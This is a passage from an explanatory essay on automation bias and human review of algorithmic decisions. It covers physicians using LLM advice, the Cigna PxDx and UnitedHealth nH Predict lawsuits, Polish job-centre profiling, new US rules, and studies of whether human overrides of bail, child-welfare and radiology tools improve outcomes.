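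The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted the model's answer in 64.3 per cent of cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer in 64.6 per cent of cases where they had been right and the model was wrong. A perfect reviewer would score 100 per cent on both measures, while one who always deferred would score 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second. The physicians were using judgement, but they still gave up a right answer about a third of the time when the model wrongly contradicted it.

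### Checking a language model's advice

The physicians' response to wrong advice depended heavily on whether they thought the cited sources supported it. Chanda and colleagues asked them to judge whether each source supported the model's answer. When physicians who had been right thought no source supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own view in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own view in only 8 of 23.

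Citations make an answer easier to check, but they make a wrong answer more persuasive if the source appears to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive citations at random, so a physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The assistant used Llama 4 Scout, an older model. A newer one should make fewer mistakes, but physicians might find those that remain just as convincing. If a language model told Mrs Pryor's officer that she was independent and cited "manages with a shower chair" from the notes, the quotation would be accurate, and he might not read the rest of them.

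Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. The researchers compared the clinical notes of doctors who had its help with the notes of those who didn't, to check whether doctors were copying its assessments. They found no significant difference, including in diagnoses and treatment plans, and regard this as compelling evidence against direct copying. It is weaker evidence against harmful deference, because a few wrong suggestions could have misled doctors without changing the overall pattern of their notes.

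Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the creditor asks to win by default because the debtor hasn't responded. The court should check that the creditor has met certain requirements, such as showing when the debtor last paid. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the ruling.

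They then trained 66 law students to review such cases and gave some of them a language model's recommendations, with quotations from the files. These students were 6 per cent more accurate than the others on the average requirement, and 26 per cent faster. On whether the creditor had proved the last payment date and sued in time, accuracy rose from 78 to 88 per cent.

The students caught most of the model's mistakes. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the model got right, but the recommendations helped them overall. Worledge and colleagues caution that court staff have more experience than the students and less time for each case.

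The task suited this kind of checking because the answers to most of the questions were in the file. An officer could use a language model in the same way to find out whether anyone had recorded that Mrs Pryor's daughter moved out. But he can't use a quotation to check how many hours of care someone should get for two or three bad mornings a week. If the software recommends five hours, he has to rely on his own judgement to reject it, and the recommendation may already have influenced his judgement.

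## Time, workload and pressure to agree

Even an officer who knows about automation bias and wants to resist it has limited time for each file. Suppose the officer handling Mrs Pryor's case has 60 files to finish in a seven-hour day. He can approve a score in two minutes, but changing one takes him 20, because he has to write reasons and work out the new hours. Approving everything would take 120 of his 420 minutes. Each change adds 18 minutes, so he can make at most 16 changes a day. If 20 of the scores are wrong, at least four people will get the wrong hours, unless he leaves some files unfinished.

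An employer can add to this pressure by measuring how many files its staff finish or how closely they follow the software. Reports about the large American health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth describe both practices, and both companies now face lawsuits over them.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on internal Cigna documents it had examined with another outlet, The Capitol Forum. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

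The health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had listed the conditions for which it would cover each test or treatment. When a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for refusal and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims. Former employees said that these doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former employee said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

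At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 cases take 100 hours, less than a third of the roughly 340 hours that a doctor on a 40-hour week works in two months. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, and Cigna would have needed about 147 doctors working full time on these refusals. A routine blood test may not need ten minutes of review, but even one minute per case would have occupied about 15 doctors.

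One Cigna medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked day and night for all 59 days, she could have given each claim 42 seconds. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, so a doctor who stopped to read a file would have looked slower than her colleagues.

The savings depended on this speed. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without question. The expense of human review had protected patients with small claims until PxDx removed it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 additional refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or about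 $135 a claim. A proper review would probably have cost more than that, so refusing these claims made financial sense only if they got little or no human review.

On paper, Cigna's process resembled the Norwegian immigration directorate's practice of sending only possible refusals to a person, and Cigna's doctors had the power to disagree. This design is sound only if the organisation employs enough people to consider the cases it sends them.

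Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that PxDx reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. That distinction is fair, but patients whose claims are rejected still get the bill. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, owed $350 for a blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. Cigna paid only after he appealed twice and an outside doctor found the test medically necessary.

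Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, defended it by saying it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. If he is right about a particular claim, more review time would not have changed the result. But someone has to look at the patient's circumstances to know that, and two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received lacked even basic information about the patient.

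### What the Cigna lawsuit has established

Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, because doctors approved the refusals.

In March 2025 a federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He held that Cigna could not reasonably read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also considered a California statute that allows only a competent licensed clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that a doctor who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

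The 1.2-second figure is an allegation. At this stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true and asks whether the conduct it describes would break the law. He therefore ruled on what a 1.2-second review would mean legally, not on whether Cigna's doctors had really been that fast.

The judge ruled partly in Cigna's favor. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified terms in their plans that covered the treatments. He also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, had never gone through PxDx. Cigna produced a sworn statement to that effect, and the plaintiffs had no evidence against it. People who suspect that software refused their claim may be wrong, and they usually have no way to check.

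In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, without offering its own, and said that medical directors could approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". If the true average were ten times as long, the doctors would have had 12 seconds to review all of that. Cigna's list also leaves out the patient's medical records, which a doctor would need to recognise an exception.

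By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. The documents should eventually show how long the doctors took, but that will be more than five years after the refusals.

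### A prediction of how long someone needs care

UnitedHealth's case is about how many days an older person may stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth has managed this care for UnitedHealth's plans since July 2019, using a tool called nH Predict.

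The tool compares a patient with about six million earlier ones, according to Wendell Potter, a prominent critic of the insurance industry, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). From this comparison, it estimates how many days the patient will stay, how much function she may regain and how much help she will need at home. Staff can use these estimates to order a walking frame or arrange a carer before she leaves.

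Suppose Mrs Pryor breaks her hip and the tool predicts a 17-day stay. If 17 days is the median for people like her, half of them stayed longer. Provided the earlier patients stayed as long as they needed, even a perfectly accurate prediction would be too short for half of these patients. The prediction is useful for planning her discharge, but it is a poor reason to end her care on day 17.

Potter, citing the health news outlet STAT, writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the tool projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1 per cent is about four hours. If naviHealth applied the target to an average over many patients, staff could still let Mrs Pryor stay an extra week, but only if others left early enough to offset it. Either way, with a target this tight,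 staff could be disciplined for ordinary differences between patients.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows each patient's stay. Coordinators may approve more care but may not refuse it. When they can't tell whether care is still medically necessary, they refer the case to a physician serving as medical director. UnitedHealth says only these physicians refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to the individual "without relying on nH Predict".

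Even if that is entirely true, the tool could still affect who loses care. The company says coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient should stay, although the coordinators make the final choice of date. Care may end at each review. Suppose a physician wrongly ends care in 5 per cent of reviews. A patient who has one review has a 5 per cent risk of wrongly losing care, and for a patient who has four, the risk is about 19 per cent (1 minus 0.95 to the power of 4). A prediction that brings the first review forward could shorten stays even if no physician ever saw the prediction.

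The physicians' workload is unknown. UnitedHealth Group reports about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or roughly 16 coordinators for each physician. If every coordinator referred one case a day, a physician working eight hours would have half an hour for each case. If every coordinator referred three, the physician would have ten minutes. The company has not had to disclose which estimate is closer, though the time per case would be better evidence of the quality of review than the physicians' qualifications are.

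### The Lokken case

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped. Potter writes that Lokken's family disagreed with the decision and paid for nearly a year of care themselves, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*), alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care.

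The "90 per cent error rate" often attributed to the tool comes from the complaint. It is the share of challenged refusals that were reversed, and patients challenged very few, so it does not measure how often the tool is wrong.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the main question is now whether they did.

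The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, did not answer that question, and the magistrate judge explicitly left for later whether the tool makes coverage decisions. But she ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about this care.

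She did not require the source code or the data behind the tool. The code might show how the tool arrived at 17 days, but the plaintiffs can probably manage without either, because the staff records should show whether anyone was penalized for allowing 25.

In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth also argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the claims review process they had been promised. On this theory, a member could lose money even if the refusal was medically correct, because she had paid for a clinician's judgement and didn't receive it. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked permission to add a defence based on the official approval of its prices, and the plaintiffs objected that it was too late.

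In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek the court's permission to represent everyone affected, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The caption of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) lists the estates of Carol Clemens and William Hull, whom the company's February filing had listed as plaintiffs themselves. A remedy that takes four years may come too late for people this old.

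### The Senate's figures

The most widely cited evidence about UnitedHealth's refusals is *Refusal of Recovery*, a report published in October 2024 by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It covers how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers handled care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9 per cent of requests for such care in 2020, 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. Its refusal rate for nursing facilities alone was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

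The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited the report when it ordered the disclosures, noting that refusals had more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to look for documents, but it doesn't show that the tool was the cause. UnitedHealth brought in a new contractor, new staff and new procedures along with the software. The pandemic also makes 2020 an unusual baseline.

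The Senate staff's figures also do not match the lawsuit, because they count requests for approval before care began, whereas Lokken's care ended after he had been admitted. UnitedHealth says that its physicians never relied on nH Predict to refuse such requests, and that coordinators have not used it to review them since May 2023. The May 2023 date suggests that coordinators did use it for something before then. The figures establish that UnitedHealth became much stricter, and the staff records may help to show whether this was because of nH Predict.

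### Poland's job centres

Clerks in Poland's public job centres could easily overrule the software that profiled unemployed people, but they almost never did. From 2014, the software sorted people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers to questions about things such as age, education, disability and willingness to work, and the computer then assigned a profile. People in the third profile, classed as the hardest to place in work, had access to very little of the ordinary help with finding a job.

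Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, obtained and published. Their reasons for leaving the profile unchanged included a lack of time to consider it, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

The clerks' reasons make it less likely that they rarely made changes because the computer was usually right. A long queue or a strict supervisor has nothing to do with whether a profile fits the person. Training might have reduced the clerks' belief that the computer was objective, which is a form of automation bias, but it would not have given them more time or made it safer to disagree.

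The rate may understate how often clerks disagreed, since some may have adjusted the answers instead. But an organisation should worry if its staff would rather adjust them than use a power they officially have.

In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling scheme because the government had set out the data to be collected in a regulation, although the constitution required a statute. The Tribunal did not base its ruling on the clerks' workload or on how rarely they intervened. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019.

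### Rules that followed

American regulators have responded to automated refusals of care mainly by specifying who must decide and what that person must consider.

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's circumstances, including her medical history, her physician's recommendations and her clinical notes. A physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare explained in guidance that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a facility, but may not end her care based on the prediction alone. The insurer must first check her actual condition.

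This rule addresses the central allegation in *Lokken* almost exactly, although it came too late for most of the plaintiffs, whose refusals date from 2022 to March 2024. It would stop an insurer from ending Mrs Pryor's care just because day 17 had arrived. But it doesn't set a minimum time for the review or forbid managers from rewarding staff whose patients leave on time.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The tools may not rely solely on data about groups, and regulators can inspect them.

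The rule about who may refuse care is older than SB 1120. The judge applied the same provision to Cigna, whose defence was that doctors had signed. SB 1120 mostly adds a clearer statement of what a doctor must consider before signing. A 1.2-second review would plainly break the law, but a regulator would need records of how long doctors took to detect it. California generally requires insurers to decide ordinary requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours. These deadlines protect patients from waiting, but they also push doctors to work faster if an insurer doesn't hire enough of them. The state law doesn't govern Medicare Advantage plans, so it would not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California.

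The newest scheme, by contrast, brings more automated review into Medicare. The traditional programme, which the government runs, has seldom required approval before treatment. Potter reports that it made fewer than 400,000 decisions on such approval in 2023, while Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million. In January 2026 Medicare began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. If a provider doesn't request approval in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays.

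A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves. Suppose a company's share is 10 per cent and a nerve stimulator costs $20,000. A refusal that stands earns the company $2,000, and an approval earns nothing. If its clinician spends another hour on the file and finds that the patient needs the implant, the company pays for the hour and loses the $2,000. Medicare adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' work and can audit their decisions. These checks should discourage careless refusals, but they have to outweigh the financial reward for refusing.

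| Rule | Who must decide a refusal | Time for each case | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule, since January 2024 | A physician or other suitable professional reviews it, using the individual's records | No minimum | Does not bar targets for length of stay |
| California's SB 1120, since January 2025 | A licensed physician or other competent professional | No minimum; deadlines limit how long the patient waits | Does not address how insurers reward reviewers |
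| WISeR, since January 2026 | A licensed clinician | No minimum | Pays companies a share of savings, adjusted for quality |

Savings are a poor measure of WISeR's results, because a company can save money by refusing care that people need as well as care they don't. Some of the savings will also come from Medicare's sharp cut to what it pays for skin substitutes, which began in the same month as the trial and should have reduced spending even without any reviews. A better early sign would be the hours clinicians spent on refusals, compared with the number of refusals. ProPublica needed only an average time and a total to show how little attention Cigna's patients may have received.

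## Whether human overrides make decisions better

An officer with the time and authority to disagree with the software may still be wrong when he does. Overrides reduce mistakes only if they correct more than they create, and researchers have tested this mainly in child protection, criminal courts and medicine.

### The break-even point

Suppose the software gets a share *e* of its results wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those wrong results that a reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of right results that he wrongly changes. After review, a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases were wrong and stayed wrong, and a share (1 − *e*)*f* were right until he changed them. The final error rate is the sum of the two:

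*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Human review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more wrong decisions than they introduce. If the error rate without review is *e*, and reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong decisions and spoil a share *f* of the right ones, review helps only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose Mrs Pryor's care office gets 10 per cent of its results wrong, and the officer wrongly changes 5 per cent of the right ones. In 1,000 cases, he changes 45 of the 900 right results to wrong ones, so his review reduces errors only if he corrects more than 45 of the 100 wrong ones. If he corrects 60, 85 people end up with the wrong hours instead of 100.

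The table gives the catch rate that a reviewer has to exceed at other error rates.

| Software's error rate | Reviewer spoils 5% of right results | Reviewer spoils 1% of right results |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 45% | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% |
| 2% | Impossible | 49% |

In the bottom row, a reviewer who wrongly changes 5 per cent of correct results does harm even if he catches every error, because he replaces 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases with 49 new ones. Reviewers therefore need to be more cautious when the software is more accurate, and a review process that was useful with an old system may do harm with its replacement.

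The break-even point also varies within a caseload. If the points table is wrong for 40 per cent of applicants whose abilities change from day to day, an officer who wrongly overrides 5 per cent of correct results needs to fix only 7.5 per cent of the errors in that group to break even. His overrides could improve decisions for that group while making them worse for everyone else.

### Unequal costs and disputed answers

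The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the officer gives more hours to 30 people who had too few and, by mistake, to 45 who had enough, which adds 15 errors overall. If going without needed care is twice as bad as getting unneeded care, he has still reduced the total harm, because he has removed 60 units and added 45. No experiment can show whether twice as bad is the right weight.

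It can also be unclear what a correct decision would have achieved. American courts often use scores that predict whether an arrested person will commit a new offence or miss a court date if released. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that such a score does not predict whether cash bail would change the outcome. Bail makes no difference for people who would be rearrested either way or stay out of trouble either way. In other cases, it prevents a new arrest or makes one more likely. Similarly, a home care score might predict that Mrs Pryor will fall again but not whether five more hours of help would prevent it.

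Imai and colleagues applied this approach to 9,855 cases from a randomised trial in Utah. The estimated value of the judges' decisions fell sharply as the researchers raised the penalties assigned to bail and to regret over imposing it needlessly. It fell much faster than the value of a simple rule fitted to the data. The comparison favours the rule, because the researchers refitted it for each set of penalties, while the judges had decided only once.

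There is no agreed right answer to how many hours of home care a person should get, so a study of whether overrides improve these decisions would first have to choose a standard, such as the judgement of a clinical panel. Anyone who defends overrides because they correct mistakes also needs such a standard, though the moral arguments for a human decision don't depend on the number of errors.

### Screeners who saw the wrong score

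A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some of the best evidence that reviewers can recognise a wrong result. When someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, county staff decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time the fault gave the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real records, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low.

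In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues recalculated the tool's scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. The tool flagged the highest-risk reports for "mandatory" investigation, though staff could decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all flagged reports, but only 57 per cent of those flagged wrongly because of the fault.

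Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the investigated reports that should have scored higher led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated reports. Staff had apparently noticed real risks that the displayed scores did not reflect.

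It is less clear that their overrides improved decisions overall. Staff declined 43 per cent of the wrong flags, but also 34 per cent of all flags. For most of the declined flags to be wrong, about 40 per cent of all flags would have to be wrong, but the fault had left most scores at or near their correct values. By the tool's own standard, staff therefore probably declined more correct flags than wrong ones. That standard may itself be the wrong one, since a correct high score doesn't prove that a family needs an investigation. Staff also had to consider what the caller had said and whether someone had recently investigated the family.

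### Racial gaps in the same county

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated in Allegheny County would have been 20 percentage points if the county's screening tool had decided alone, compared with 9 when staff made the decisions.

The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points. This supported the main finding that staff reduced the racial disparity.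 The tool had originally looked more accurate than the staff, by 51 per cent to 46.5, but with the corrected data it looked less accurate, by 48.4 per cent to 50.4. The researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better.

The researchers also cautioned that their measure of accuracy may not show how well staff achieved what they were trying to do. It was based on the outcomes the tool predicts, such as whether the county later places a child in foster care, but interviews showed that staff were pursuing different aims.

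A smaller racial gap doesn't by itself prove that decisions are better, because the children's needs may differ by race. But the gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, and staff overrides kept it from more than doubling, as it would have under full automation.

The tool may also have improved staff decisions. Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing it reduced the differences between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home, apparently while improving welfare for both groups. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers a risk score reduced unwarranted racial differences in investigations of low-risk children. If both findings hold, the staff and the tool each corrected for a bias in the other.

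### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

The strongest evidence against overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. Judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases, rejecting 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

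A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or face a new arrest, even if she is good at choosing whom to release. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from the results of lenient judges, who released almost everyone with a given score. They could do this because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

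On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 more cases for every 1,000 people released. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

This is an unusually clean test because the law allows bail judges in the city to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. A judge therefore can't easily defend a bad prediction by saying she had another aim.

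A court couldn't use the study to limit overrides to the best judges. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, and the better judges were similar to the others in age, politics and years of experience. The only notable difference in background was that far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

### Sentencing, and older comparisons

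Judges' overrides in sentencing are harder to assess because judges have several legitimate aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies. The judges changed their sentences in response, but they systematically departed from the recommendations in ways that suggested other goals. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

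This is evidence against the hope that a good prediction will improve decisions on its own, but it is weaker evidence that the judges were wrong. A judge may give a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because she thinks he is less to blame, even if she accepts that young people reoffend more often. If researchers measure only reoffending, the shorter sentence will look like a mistake.

The influential paper *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) found that an algorithm could choose whom to release before trial much better than judges did. The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded from it that judges often treat meaningless variation as informative. Later work by the economist Ashesh Rambachan reaches a less sweeping conclusion. He estimates that at least 20 per cent of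 New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, though the true share could be higher.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The results of a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, were more favourable to human judgement. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history that comes with a recommendation on cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

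When the judge decided without seeing the score, the decision differed from the score's recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases. When the judge saw the score, agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, but the judge's error rate did not change significantly. Always following the recommendation would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who would have caused no trouble.

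The comparison between the judge and the score depends on how bad each kind of mistake is considered to be. For missed court dates, the data clearly favoured the judge only if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. For new violent crime, the data favoured the judge if unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a release that led to violence. Many people would give unnecessary bail much less weight than that, and for them the comparison is inconclusive. The data did not clearly favour the score at any weighting the researchers tried.

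The Dane County study and the bail study by Angelova and colleagues measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested whether judges or the algorithm were better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. In Dane County, when the judge did not see the score, the algorithm recommended cash bail for about 36 per cent of people and the judge imposed it on about 25 per cent. Some of the judge's advantage may therefore have come from the algorithm being too strict, which the county could fix by changing the threshold for recommending cash bail. The two studies also tested different algorithms and judges.

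Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts behind the score to the language model Llama 3 and asked it to decide. It too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. That finding is now mostly of historical interest, since models have improved greatly and this one had only a dozen facts about each person. The results for the Public Safety Assessment are less dated, because it is still a simple points system that doesn't improve with language models.

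Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on courts in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Both sides of the argument may therefore overstate how much these tools have changed those decisions.

### People working with stronger models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields, most of them on older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations on average. When the person was better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

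The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and had covered 420 papers by late October. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI by itself, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers.

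More capable models have not yet solved the problem, but the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably contains few tests of the latest models. It also covers tasks such as writing, where nobody reviews a decision about another person.

"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, since an organisation may not know in advance which is better. It is still the right standard for an agency that could let the software decide alone. For example, the law students who checked debt cases with a language model became more accurate, but that doesn't show that their review improved on the model's own answers.

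In the analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, whereas the experiments described earlier mostly found that explanations didn't help people reject bad advice. These findings can both be true, because if the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people accept more of its answers will raise their scores, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues treat their result about explanations as exploratory, along with their finding that combinations did better when people and AI divided the work.

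An experiment with radiologists suggests why a second opinion adds less than expected. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also wrongly treated those predictions as independent of their own judgement, even though both came from the same image. If a shadow on an X-ray looks like a tumour to both the radiologist and the AI, they may agree only because the shadow is misleading.

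Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. A care office could similarly use the points table to decide routine applications and send unusual ones to an officer before he sees a score. However, the officer would never see a file that looked as routine as Mrs Pryor's.

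### What the reviewer knows that the software doesn't

These results differ considerably, but much of the pattern makes sense if overrides help when the reviewer has relevant information the software lacks. The staff in Allegheny County had heard the call and could look up the correct records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The radiologists benefited from facts about the patient that the AI didn't have.

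Angelova and colleagues' bail study allows a more direct test of this idea. They built a model that predicted judges' release decisions using only the information the algorithm had. The best judges did better than the model of their own behaviour, so the other information they considered must have been useful. The remaining judges did worse than the model of theirs, and would have made fewer mistakes if they had responded to the algorithm's information in their usual way and ignored everything else.

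Extra information can therefore do harm. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they gave far more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and money.

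An override is most likely to help when it uses facts the points table leaves out, as when Mrs Pryor's officer raises her hours because the notes describe mornings when she can't bathe. He could also raise them because he thinks four points for repeated falls is too few. But the table already counts her falls, so he would be replacing the committee's weight with his own. The evidence from judges suggests he would often be wrong. If he is right, the office should change the weight for everyone who falls.

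A language model that reads the notes would take away part of the officer's advantage. It would still lack any information that nobody had written down, such as whether Mrs Pryor has stopped bathing on the days when she is alone. The officer could find that out by ringing her.

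## Review after the decision: complaints and appeals

An office could use the points table to decide every application and have an officer review only the cases of people who object. An officer who must review all 60 files in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If he reviews only the six whose applicants object, he has 70 minutes for each, which is enough to read the notes and ring the applicant. He also hears from the people most likely to know facts the software lacks, such as that a daughter has moved out.

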